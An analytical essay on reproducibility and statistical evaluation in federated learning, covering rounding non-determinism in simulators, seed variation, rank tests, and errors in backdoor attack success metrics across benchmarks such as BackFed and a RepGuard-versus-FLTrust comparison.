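In *Non-determinism only when number of clients is increased*, a post on Flower's discussion forum, pgcampana reported that repeated runs with two clients agreed exactly, but runs with five agreed only in the first round. The last decimals began to differ in the second round, and the differences then grew. Another user had solved the same problem by sorting the client models by client number before averaging them. The contrast between two and five clients fits the idea that the order of the models caused the differences, because a + b and b + a always round to the same result, so order matters only when adding at least three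 numbers. If the clients' own training had been irregular, the runs with two clients would probably have differed too.

Azuma and Nishio's diagnosis is less conclusive. In ten Flower runs with the same seed, they recorded one client's model outputs for a single image at the start of each round. The outputs were identical in round 1, differed by about 10⁻⁶ in round 2, and visibly spread apart from round 3. Azuma and Nishio attribute this to the order of aggregation. But no client has trained yet at the start of round 1, so the difference in round 2 could also come from rounding during the clients' training. A GPU splits a large sum into parts, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that the result depends on the order in which the GPU combines them. The better evidence is that fixing the order worked for the forum user and for Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues.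 In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), their Flower runs gave identical results when the server added updates in a fixed order.

Some aggregation rules are more exposed to this effect than others. The coordinate-wise median sorts the client values, so its output doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. With a rule that selects updates, a rounding error can change which client is selected, as Gillespie showed for MultiKrum. Azuma and Nishio ran only FedAvg, so the effect on a given defence may be larger or smaller than 0.18 points.

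### How a rounding error grows

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network twice under identical conditions, except that in the second run they changed one initial weight by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three, when one model was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to 0.12 points, at an accuracy of about 90%.

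They then repeated the experiment 100 times, changing one randomly chosen weight each time. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, nearly as much as the 0.26 points they found when they varied the initial weights, the data order and everything else together. This variation comes from how multi-layer networks train. The same change had no effect on accuracy in linear models, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce the variation.

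Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirm that disturbing one weight early in training makes otherwise identical runs diverge, and find that this sensitivity falls rapidly as training goes on. Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline: when they kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting it vary, the final scatter was nearly as large as before. This may be because Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the random variation continue to the end. Federated training without a fixed aggregation order is closer to the second case, because every aggregation can add a new rounding error.

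Numerical noise was about four-fifths as large as the total scatter in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, but only about a seventh as large in the Flower runs. Five rounds may have been too few for rounding errors to have their full effect, and the unseeded Flower runs may have varied in ways that ordinary training does not, such as in which clients took part. Treating 0.18 points as a constant of the simulator and subtracting it from the results of longer experiments would therefore be a mistake.

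### Making runs repeatable

Simulators can avoid the problems of shared generators by giving every client its own. According to BlazeFL's documentation, its generators cover Python, NumPy and PyTorch operations on both the CPU and the GPU. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) describes a finer division, in which the program derives random streams from the experiment's seed, the round, the client and the phase of execution. One client's draws then cannot change another client's random numbers. Separate streams also help when comparing defences, because the extra random batches that an FLTrust server draws no longer change which clients it samples. The protection fails if any part of the program still uses the global generator, as some random image-cropping and flipping routines do.

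BlazeFL fixes the order of addition by reading the clients' results in the order in which the server sampled the clients, regardless of who finishes first. This makes the rounding error the same every time, but it does not make the sum more accurate. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) used a different simulator and fixed the order by switching off that simulator's pool of parallel threads. BlazeFL's timings suggest that this is unnecessary. On a fast server it was up to 3.1 times as fast as Flower with the small network, although Flower was slightly faster with the two largest networks on the workstation. The two simulators ran under different versions of Python, so the timings are not a strict comparison.

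Rounding also depends on the hardware and the versions of the numerical libraries, so the software environment has to stay the same. Flower rebuilds that environment for each simulation, and Gwardys and colleagues found that package versions changed between runs until they pinned them. Azuma and Nishio got identical results from repeated runs on each of two machines, but they do not claim that results would match between the machines. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* recommends storing the full configuration, source code version and environment details with every result, but warns that the recorded version does not capture edits made to the source files after that version.

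A random seed doesn't control the order in which GPU libraries add numbers, so making them deterministic requires a separate setting. Summers and Dinneen report that deterministic operation reduces speed by about 15%.

### An identical repeat is not a second observation

In each BlazeFL mode, the ten runs produce identical results, so they count statistically as one run. Nine exact copies of a successful run therefore do not lower the upper limit on a defence's failure rate.

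The seeded Flower runs are easier to misread because their results still vary. A standard deviation of 0.18 points over ten runs gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.13 points for FedAvg's mean accuracy under this one seed. Ten unseeded runs, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, would give ±0.89 points. A paper that repeated one seed ten times and reported the narrower interval as its method's uncertainty would understate that uncertainty by a factor of about seven.

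Exact repeats have other uses. Other researchers can check a published result bit for bit, and a programmer who reorganises the code can tell whether its behaviour has changed. Exact repeats also make paired comparisons cleaner. If two defences start from the same model, with the same clients and batches, the honest updates in the first round are identical, so any difference in the new global model comes from the aggregation rules.

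The pairing is less exact from the second round on, because two defences almost always produce first-round models that differ by far more than one bit, and Summers and Dinneen's experiment shows that a one-bit difference is enough to change the course of training. Suppose that two defences are equally good but produce slightly different models, and that their final accuracies vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.21 points as in that experiment. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.30 points. One defence could therefore lead by 0.4 points by chance, and a deterministic simulator would reproduce that lead every time it ran the same seed, although another seed could reverse it.

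*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) treats variation across seeds separately from exact replay. Its experiments use fixed, published lists of seeds. The comparison of agents uses five seeds per setting and reports the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. The deterministic GPU setting is turned on only when someone needs an exact replay.

### Numerical noise and differences between methods

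Azuma and Nishio tested only one aggregation rule, so their results don't show how 0.18 points compares with the difference between two rules in the same setting. The difference between two Flower runs of the same rule with the same seed would have a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2 ≈ 0.25 points, and would exceed half a point about one time in twenty.

Many published differences are in that range. *ORDERS* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting federated models to individual clients, gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for five training seeds on one fixed partition. In one of two evaluations, the proposed method beat a variant labelled "uniform" by 0.11 to 0.48 points, depending on the seed, and beat FedPer, a competing method, by 0.68 to 2.62 points. Noise as large as in the seeded Flower runs could account for any one of the leads over "uniform", but hardly for the largest lead over FedPer.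 Changing the seed can affect accuracy much more than either kind of rounding does. In *FedGPS* (2025), it moved accuracy by two points or more in some scenarios.

*FedHV* (2026), a study of federated training with several objectives, reports noise of this kind. Its three series of experiments each included the same default configuration with the same seeds, but the results differed by up to a few tenths of a point. *FedHV* therefore compares configurations only within a series. This avoids differences caused by changes in the environment between series, but runs within a series can still differ because the order of addition can vary.

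## Five hundred configurations, each run once

Azuma and Nishio repeated a few configurations ten times each. In August 2026, Mazumdar, Rakesh and Samanta published a benchmark of 500 configurations, each run once. The configurations combine five aggregation methods, five datasets, five network architectures and four conditions. One condition has no attack. In the other three, malicious clients flip the sign of their updates, corrupt them with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, or plant a backdoor.

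Trimmed mean did best on clean data, with an accuracy of 76.02% and a mean rank of 1.70 among the five methods. Krum had the highest accuracy under sign-flipping and Gaussian corruption. A plausible explanation is that Krum leaves out flipped or noisy updates because they tend to lie far from the honest ones, but throws away useful updates when there are no attackers.

Mazumdar and colleagues rightly call their results descriptive. With one seed per configuration, their benchmark cannot measure how much a score would change under another seed. Reporting 76.02% to two decimals implies more precision than such runs can give. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, even an average over 25 of them has a standard error of 0.2 points.

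### What breadth can replace

Whether 25 single runs per method are enough depends on the question. Suppose the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 3 points across datasets and 2 points across seeds within one dataset and architecture. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores any effect of the architecture. The table gives the standard error of the estimated difference, in points.

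| Design | Runs per method | Average over similar datasets | One particular configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets, 5 architectures, 1 seed | 25 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| 5 datasets, 5 architectures, 5 seeds | 125 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| 1 dataset, 1 architecture, 25 seeds | 25 | 3.03 | 0.4 |

Running five seeds instead of one takes five times the computation but barely makes the overall average more precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five datasets. When the question is which method is better overall, varied configurations can replace repeated seeds, and 25 varied runs provide far more evidence than 25 repeats of one configuration.

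Testing many configurations is no substitute for repeated runs when a reader wants to know about one of them. If Krum beats trimmed mean on one dataset with one architecture, a single run can't show whether Krum won because of that combination or because of the seed. *When Does Trust Help?* warns that the scatter in its stress tests would make a single-seed reading of any one cell unreliable. A reader who looks up their own dataset and architecture in a table of 500 single-run cells is relying on such a reading.

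The example also assumes that random variation is independent across configurations. If five architectures share one partition of a dataset, an unlucky partition affects all five results, and its effect averages out over at most five datasets.

### The Friedman test and the critical difference

The Friedman test checks whether differences in average rank are larger than chance would produce. For each dataset–architecture pair, it ranks the methods from 1 (best) to k (worst), giving tied methods the average of their ranks. It then averages each method's ranks over all N pairs. If the methods were equally good, every mean rank would be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 3 for five methods. The test statistic measures the departure from that value:

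χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) · Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Here Rⱼ is the mean rank of method j. For five methods, a statistic above 9.49 is significant at the 5% level.

Ranks have the advantage that a dataset with accuracies around 95% counts as much as one with accuracies around 50%. But they discard the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40.

A significant Friedman test shows only that some methods differ. The Nemenyi test then compares them in pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

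CD = q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

For five methods at the 5% level, q is 2.728, a value that allows for the ten possible pairs.

Both formulas require N independent comparisons, and the right value of N for this benchmark is debatable. The benchmark has 25 dataset–architecture pairs, but each dataset appears in five of them. If a dataset suits trimmed mean, it may do so with all five architectures. Counting all 25 pairs gives a critical difference of 1.22 ranks, while counting only the five datasets gives 2.73.

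The effective number of independent pairs is probably between 5 and 25. If results on the same dataset have a correlation of ρ, the 25 pairs are equivalent to 25/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, that is 8.3 pairs, which gives a critical difference of 2.11.

Much of what the tests can show follows from trimmed mean's mean rank of 1.70 on clean data. Five ranks always add up to 15, so the other four methods' mean ranks add up to 13.3 and average 3.33.

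| Independent comparisons | Critical difference | Trimmed mean is significantly better than methods with a mean rank above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.22 | 2.92 |
| 8.3 | 2.11 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 4.43 |

With 25 independent pairs, the Friedman statistic is at least 21.1, its value if the other four methods were tied, so the p-value is at most 0.0003. At least one of those four must have a mean rank of 3.33 or more, so trimmed mean is significantly better than at least one of them. It is significantly better than the runner-up only if the runner-up's mean rank is above 2.92, which would require the mean ranks of the other four methods to be close together.

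With five independent datasets, the Friedman statistic could be anywhere from 4.2 (p = 0.38) to 17.1 (p = 0.002), depending on the ranks of the other four methods. The Nemenyi test cannot separate trimmed mean from the second-best method, whose mean rank can be at most 3.33 and would have to reach 4.43 for the difference to be significant.

This would be true of any winner. Even if a method came first on all five datasets, its mean rank would be 1 and the other four would average 3.5, so the runner-up would be at most 2.5 ranks behind. The same limit applies to Krum's lead under sign-flipping and Gaussian corruption.

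Part of the difficulty is that the Nemenyi test is very cautious. If one method always came first and another always second, their mean ranks would differ by 1, and that difference would be significant only with at least 38 independent datasets. A sign test between the two, with Holm's correction for ten comparisons, would need only nine.

### Dropping four pairs is not a new experiment

Complete logs exist for 21 of the 25 dataset–architecture pairs, which account for 420 of the 500 configurations. The ranking on these 21 pairs is the same as on all 25, so it doesn't depend on the pairs with incomplete logs.

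The two rankings share 21 pairs, with the same seeds, so their agreement does not show that the ranking is stable. If a lucky seed put trimmed mean ahead in any of those pairs, it did so in both rankings.

Suppose that two methods are equally good and that the differences between them on the 25 pairs are independent and normally distributed. Because of the overlap, whichever method leads on average across all 25 pairs will also lead across a given 21 of them 87% of the time. If someone ran all 25 pairs again with new seeds, the same method would lead only 50% of the time. Two methods would therefore usually keep their order across the 21 pairs even if chance alone had produced it.

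### An error that more seeds would repeat

An audit of the benchmark found a separate problem with the backdoor metric, which also counted inputs that already belonged to the attacker's target class. For example, if the attacker wanted every picture with a trigger to be labelled "truck", the metric counted a picture of a truck with the trigger as a successful attack when the model labelled it "truck", even though that label was correct.

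This mistake is easy to make because the usual definition of the attack success rate (ASR) does not specify which inputs should carry the trigger. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in oilfield networks, avoids the mistake by excluding traffic that was already normal. The attacker in the study wants malicious traffic classified as "Normal", and the ASR is the share of triggered attack flows that receive this label.

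The error can reverse a ranking. In an example with a test set of 10,000 images in ten equal classes, 1,000 images belong to the target class. The figures for the two defences are invented.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Other images given the target label, out of 9,000 | 270 | 450 |
| Target-class images given the target label, out of 1,000 | 950 | 600 |
| Correct ASR | 3.0% | 5.0% |
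| ASR with target-class images included | 12.2% | 10.5% |

Defence A is better at stopping the backdoor, but B scores better on the faulty metric because B's model often fails to recognise trucks. The size of the error also depends on the number of classes. On a dataset with two equal classes, a model that recognises 95% of the target class would have an apparent ASR of at least 47.5%, even if the trigger had no effect. Averages over datasets with different numbers of classes therefore mix errors of different sizes.

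Running 100 seeds would not correct this error. The averages would settle closer to 12.2% and 10.5%, and the narrow confidence intervals would make the wrong order look certain. Recalculating the ASR without target-class images would correct it, and may not require new training. If the logs record how often the model gave the target label to those images, the correct ASR can be calculated from the reported one. For defence A, it is (12.2 − 0.1 × 95)/0.9 = 3.0%.

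Faults of this kind are not rare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, reviewed the published code of several attacks. The official code for the A3FL attack allowed poisoned images to take values between −2 and 2, although real inputs could only lie between 0 and 1. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became much less effective. Another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data to train and test the backdoor. According to a later abstract of the paper, such bugs inflated the attacks' reported performance. Here too, repeated runs would have reproduced the inflated figures.

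### BackFed: one table, several rankings

BackFed's main comparison of aggregation rules covers eight rules, five backdoor attacks and two datasets. It trains a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and the much smaller LeNet on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer. Because the architecture changes along with the dataset, a difference between the CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST results could come from either. Mazumdar and colleagues avoid this by combining every dataset with every architecture.

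The comparison gives one value per cell, without a measure of spread. Each CIFAR-10 experiment starts from a model trained with FedAvg for 2,000 rounds. Each defence then runs for 300 rounds before the malicious clients begin their attack. Starting from a trained model saves computation and lets the attack act on a converged model. But if all experiments start from the same trained model, repeating them would not show how much the initial weights matter.

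Dao and colleagues report the ASR both as an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and as the highest value in any round. The choice of measure greatly changes the ranking. RobustLR is a rule that adjusts the step size for each parameter according to how well the clients agree on its direction. Against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, its average ASR is 11.3%, the second best of the eight rules, but its highest ASR is 100%, the worst of the eight.

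The average and maximum ASR describe the same run. The average smooths out changes between rounds but can hide a brief success by the attacker. The maximum shows that success, but it is the largest of many noisy measurements, so a rule whose ASR fluctuates more will tend to look worse. Averaging over rounds doesn't account for differences between runs, because all 30 rounds share one partition and one set of malicious clients.

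A model can also have a low ASR because its accuracy is poor. On FEMNIST, RobustLR kept the average ASR at 0.3% or less against four of the five attacks. But in a separate test without attackers, its model reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg.

The order of the rules depends just as strongly on how the attack takes place. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients poison the model whenever the server happens to select them during a window of 300 rounds. In a single-shot attack, they act in only one round, but scale up their updates to overwrite the model. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the average ASRs are:

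| Rule | Multi-shot | Single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Krum does far worse than trimmed mean against the attack with scaled updates and far better against the multi-shot attack. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled malicious updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chooses one of them. Trimmed mean can discard their extreme values. In the multi-shot attack, the malicious updates are too subtle for trimming to remove.

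The gaps are about 75 points in each direction. Even if each score had a standard deviation of 20 points across seeds, a 75-point gap would be 2.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. The size of the gaps and the mechanism together make the reversal more credible than most single-run findings. The 1.3-point gap between the median and FedAvg in the multi-shot column is too small to justify the same confidence.

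Krum's single-shot result depends largely on one choice, because Krum selects a single update and the attackers take part in only one round. With another seed, Krum might choose an honest client's update and keep the backdoor out. Krum's ASR under this attack was 0.6% on FEMNIST, compared with 75.8% on the other dataset. The dataset may explain the difference, but one run on each cannot rule out that Krum happened to choose differently.

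Converting such a table to ranks would hide the size of the differences between rules. Under one attack on FEMNIST, in which each malicious client plants part of the trigger, all eight rules have average ASRs between 0.1% and 0.3%. A Friedman test would give those differences the same weight as the 75-point gaps on CIFAR-10.

### Ranking by the worst result

The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an online ranking in the federated learning framework Velocity-FL, orders five aggregation rules by their lowest accuracy across six attacks. It uses only MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which high accuracy is easy to reach. Each score is a "mean over seeds", but the leaderboard doesn't give the number of seeds or the spread of results across them.

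| Rule | Highest accuracy under any attack | Lowest accuracy under any attack | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 96.0% | 95.7% | 1 |
| MultiKrum | 95.7% | 93.8% | 2 |
| Krum | 96.3% | 90.9% | 3 |
| FedAvg | 96.5% | 9.8% | 4 |
| ArKrum | 96.4% | 9.6% | 5 |

ArKrum has the best score of the five rules under three of the six attacks, yet it comes last overall. Its accuracy is at least 94.5% under every attack except one designed specifically against Krum. Without that attack, it would come second.

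This severity is reasonable for someone who cannot predict the attack, since an attacker will choose whatever works. The failure is also unlikely to be due to one bad seed. An average of 9.6% over several seeds is no better than guessing, so accuracy must have collapsed in nearly all of them.

The order of the last two places means much less. Labeling every MNIST test image "0" gives 9.8% accuracy, and labeling every image "6" gives 9.6%. The 0.2-point gap between FedAvg and ArKrum may reflect only which digit the ruined models predicted.

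Where no rule collapses, ranking by the worst result favours rules with steady scores, even if the others are just as good. Suppose two rules have the same true accuracy under all six attacks, but their measured scores have independent random errors, with a standard deviation of 2 points for the first rule and 0.5 points for the second. On average, the lowest of the six scores will be 2.5 points below the true accuracy for the first rule and 0.6 points below it for the second, so the second will appear 1.9 points better. This is the reverse of the selection effect that makes the best of several scores too high. It grows as the benchmark adds attacks and shrinks as scores are averaged over more seeds.

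The scores on this leaderboard are not all independent. Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan each get the same score under five of the six attacks: 90.9%, 93.8% and 95.7% respectively. This is probably because they excluded every malicious update in all five cases. If the seeds were also the same, each rule would have combined the same honest updates every time and produced the same model.

Something similar seems to have happened in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which reports the same mean and standard deviation for Krum under three different attacks. Five identical scores show that a rule was unaffected by five attacks under those seeds, but they count as only one result when estimating how accuracy varies between seeds, as do the repeated runs in BlazeFL.

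## A defence comparison repeated with six seeds instead of three

The BackFed tables and the Velocity-FL leaderboard don't report how much scores vary between seeds. *When Does Trust Help?*, an October 2026 preprint by Shiddarth Dey Tusar and Zawad Yalmie Sazid, reports this variation and what changed when they went from three seeds to six. It studies intrusion detection, in which a model sorts records of network traffic into harmless ("benign") records and various kinds of attack.

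### The experiment

The standard set-up has ten clients, a partition drawn at alpha = 0.3, and up to two malicious clients, which flip the sign of their updates and plant a backdoor. The trigger is a fixed amount added to the first few features of a traffic record, and the attacker wants the model to label any record containing it as benign. The features are standardised, so a trigger of magnitude 1 is presumably a shift of one standard deviation. Tusar and Sazid use a magnitude of 5 and five training rounds in their "harsh" regime, and a magnitude of 1 and three rounds in their "moderate" one.

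Tusar and Sazid's own defence, RepGuard, resembles FLTrust in that the server holds a small clean dataset, here at least 1,024 records that no client has. The server briefly trains its own model on these records and compares each client's model with it. Each client's trust score combines the similarity of the two models' internal features, the similarity of their outputs, and the client model's accuracy on the clean records. If the server expects f malicious clients among N, it keeps the N − 2f clients with the highest scores, which is six of ten for f = 2. It then averages their updates and mixes in its own. Tusar and Sazid also test two variants, RepGuard+ and RepGuard-Weibull.

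They ran every configuration with the same six seeds, on the Flower simulator, and compared the defences with paired tests.

### What three more seeds changed

In runs on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset with 13 traffic classes, with a trigger of magnitude 1 and alpha = 0.1, RepGuard's mean attack success rate (ASR) was 0.36 in a pilot with three seeds and 0.48 with six. If the six include the pilot's three, as the word "expanding" in the preprint suggests, the three new runs averaged 0.60.

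Chance alone easily explains a change from 0.36 to 0.60. RepGuard's standard deviation over the six seeds is 0.31. With that much spread, two independent three-run averages differ by more than 0.24 about a third of the time.

The other revision removed a finding from the pilot, which had suggested a large and significant ASR advantage over FLTrust on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a dataset with ten classes. With six seeds, the best variant, RepGuard+, had an ASR of 0.400 against FLTrust's 0.586 (p = 0.20). That p-value implies a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.14 to 0.51, so RepGuard+ could be much better than FLTrust or somewhat worse. If the true gap is 0.19, it would take about 24 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Plain RepGuard, at 0.570, was hardly different from FLTrust, so part of the gap between RepGuard+ and FLTrust may come from picking the best of three variants.

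*Beyond Power Calculations*, a paper in a psychology journal, recommends estimating how far a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect and how often it will point in the wrong direction. Suppose that the true gap on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 is 0.19 and that the paired differences are normal with a standard deviation σ of 0.31, as the six seeds suggest. With three pairs, an observed mean difference of x is significant with probability

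1 − exp(−x²/(6.17σ²))

so large overestimates pass the test more often than accurate estimates do. Over all possible outcomes, three pairs give a significant result about 10% of the time. The gap in those cases averages about 0.37, twice the true one, and in about 4% of them it favours the wrong defence. A significant pilot result that shrinks when researchers add seeds is therefore what low power should lead them to expect.

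Experiments can also show a statistically significant difference when there is no real one. Colas and colleagues ran two reinforcement learning algorithms with five seeds each and got p = 0.031, but the two later proved to perform equally well.

### Two p-values from the same six pairs

The result at alpha = 0.1 holds up better. RepGuard's ASR was 0.48 ± 0.31 (mean and standard deviation), FLTrust's was 0.86 ± 0.15 and FedAvg's was 1.00 ± 0.01. If the RepGuard and FLTrust runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.38 is about 0.05 to 0.71. If their ASRs are also normally distributed, comparing one seed per method would rank the two defences in the wrong order about 13% of the time. With this much variation between seeds, detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80% power would take over 90 seeds per method. Normality is only a rough assumption, since it would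 put FLTrust's ASR above the maximum of 1 in about one run in six.

Because the two defences share their seeds, Tusar and Sazid analyse the difference between them on each seed. For the same six pairs, the paired t-test gives p = 0.008 and the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.06, so only the t-test result is below 0.05. The preprint does not list the pairs, but we can infer a good deal about them from the two p-values.

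With six pairs, a t-test result of p = 0.008 means the mean difference is about 4.3 times its standard error. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the paired 95% interval is about 0.15 to 0.61. This is narrower than the unpaired interval because the two defences' ASRs have a correlation of about 0.76. The seed therefore seems to affect both defences, perhaps through the partition, but with only six pairs the correlation is very uncertain (its 95% interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.97). At this spread, a paired design would need about 40 seeds to detect a true difference of 0.10, while an unpaired design would need more than 90.

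The Wilcoxon p-value is presumably 0.0625, the second-lowest value possible with six seeds, so RepGuard probably won on five seeds and narrowly lost on one. It could instead have tied on one seed, for instance if both ASRs were 1.00. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, discards ties by default, and winning on all five remaining seeds gives the same p-value.

The ASRs in the next table are invented, but they reproduce the published means, standard deviations and p-values.

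| Seed | FLTrust | RepGuard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

If RepGuard's ASR on seed 1 were 0.95 instead of 0.99, it would win on all six seeds. The Wilcoxon p-value would halve to 0.031 and become significant, while the t-test's would only move from 0.008 to 0.006. If the five positive differences were divided by ten instead, the Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.0625, because the order of the differences would be the same, but the t-test's would rise to about 0.03.

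The t-test thus takes into account that RepGuard's five wins were large, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated what happens when that assumption fails. With normal data, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% even with two observations. With a strongly skewed distribution, a one-sample t-test, which is equivalent to a paired t-test when run on the differences, gave 15% false positives with three observations and still 14% with fifteen. The differences in ASR could well be skewed, since FLTrust's scores cluster near the maximum of 1 and RepGuard's do not. Skewness would also distort the Wilcoxon test, according to *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers.

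*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's t-test, which is unpaired and allows unequal variances, with a significance threshold below 0.05. Applying this test to the published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.03.

These p-values all suggest that RepGuard probably lowers the ASR at alpha = 0.1, but six seeds are too few to estimate precisely by how much. Reporting the number of seeds on which RepGuard had the lower ASR would have shown much of this directly. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) reports the number of seeds on which its method was ahead in each comparison, and makes no significance claim for experiments with only two or five seeds.

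### Eight comparisons and more

Tusar and Sazid compare RepGuard's ASR with FLTrust's in eight settings at trigger magnitude 1, four with different values of alpha and four with different numbers of malicious clients. The result at alpha = 0.1 is one of these eight. With eight comparisons, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00625 for any of them to be significant. If 0.008 is the smallest, none is significant after correction.

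The Wilcoxon test could not have reached significance with six seeds, whatever the results. Nine seeds would be enough if RepGuard won on all of them, and ten would allow for one narrow loss. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmark of neural networks for graph data, used ten seeds, and its paired t-tests and Wilcoxon tests agreed on all 18 comparisons after Holm's correction. With five seeds, the smallest possible corrected Wilcoxon p-value would have been about 0.375.

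Tusar and Sazid don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Their text gives about a dozen p-values, and only one would remain significant after Holm's correction for that number. It is the p = 0.0007 for FLTrust's lower ASR than FedAvg's on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a comparison that doesn't involve their own defence.

The correction is strict given that RepGuard has a lower mean ASR than FLTrust in all eight comparisons. The comparisons share seeds, so they are not independent, but together they make an overall advantage more plausible than any single p-value does. Averaging each seed's results over the settings and testing those six averages once would have addressed whether RepGuard has an overall advantage without needing a correction.

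The data are weaker on the narrower claim that RepGuard's advantage is concentrated in the hardest settings.

| Setting | FLTrust ASR | RepGuard ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| alpha = 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| alpha = 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| alpha = 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 1 malicious client | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 2 malicious clients | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
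| 3 malicious clients | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 malicious clients | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The advantage nearly disappears when the data are spread almost evenly, but it is about the same at alpha = 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The abstract gives the figures for alpha = 0.1, where the gap is not the largest. The t-test is significant with four malicious clients (p = 0.036) but not with two or three (p ≈ 0.07), although the gaps of 0.36 and 0.30 are too close to distinguish with six seeds.

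The rows for alpha = 0.3 and for two malicious clients appear to describe the same setting, but RepGuard's ASR is 0.64 in one and 0.68 in the other. If the seeds and settings were identical, the numerical noise that Azuma and Nishio found in Flower could explain the difference.

### The same strong trigger on three datasets

At trigger magnitude 5, the value of a defence depends on the dataset. The table gives mean ASRs over six seeds.

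| Dataset | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard | RepGuard+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.33 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 0.999 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.400 |

Testing only on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 would suggest that these defences do nothing against a strong trigger, while testing only on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 would suggest that FLTrust cuts the ASR by two-fifths. The 95% interval for FLTrust's reduction of the ASR is about 0.27 to 0.55 on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 and −0.11 to 0.15 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. These intervals do not overlap, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the difference. More seeds would narrow both intervals but would not show what to expect on a fourth dataset.

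On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the trigger magnitude matters as much as the choice of defence. At magnitude 0.5, the ASR was 0.40 for FedAvg, 0.23 for FLTrust and 0.10 for RepGuard. At magnitude 2 and above, the ASR was about 1.0 for all three.

RepGuard did improve ordinary classification under the strong trigger. Tusar and Sazid measure this mainly by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, RepGuard reached 0.683 ± 0.012, FLTrust 0.626 ± 0.056 and FedAvg 0.296 ± 0.042. The p-value of 0.040 for RepGuard against FLTrust corresponds to an interval of about 0.004 to 0.11 for the gain, so the true improvement could be negligible.

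Tusar and Sazid attribute FedAvg's low ASR on NF-ToN-IoT to a weak classifier. If that is right, the threefold higher ASR with defences does not show that defences help the attacker. Malicious clients also flip the sign of their updates, which damages an undefended model, and a model that has learned little about the features may not respond when those features change. RobustLR's low ASR on FEMNIST likewise came with poor accuracy.

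A weak classifier can also produce a high ASR, which complicates the result on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. About 96% of the traffic in that dataset is benign. A model that labelled every record benign would have an ASR of 100% without any backdoor, and a balanced accuracy (the share of records classified correctly in each class, averaged across classes) of 0.10. FedAvg's balanced accuracy was 0.152, against 0.234 for FLTrust and 0.281 for RepGuard+. FedAvg's ASR of 0.999 may therefore be partly due to ordinary failure to recognise attacks, and the defences' apparent benefit may be partly due to better classification. Training gave extra weight to rare classes, which works against this failure but may not prevent it. Measuring how often each model labels attack records benign without the trigger would separate the backdoor's effect from poor classification.

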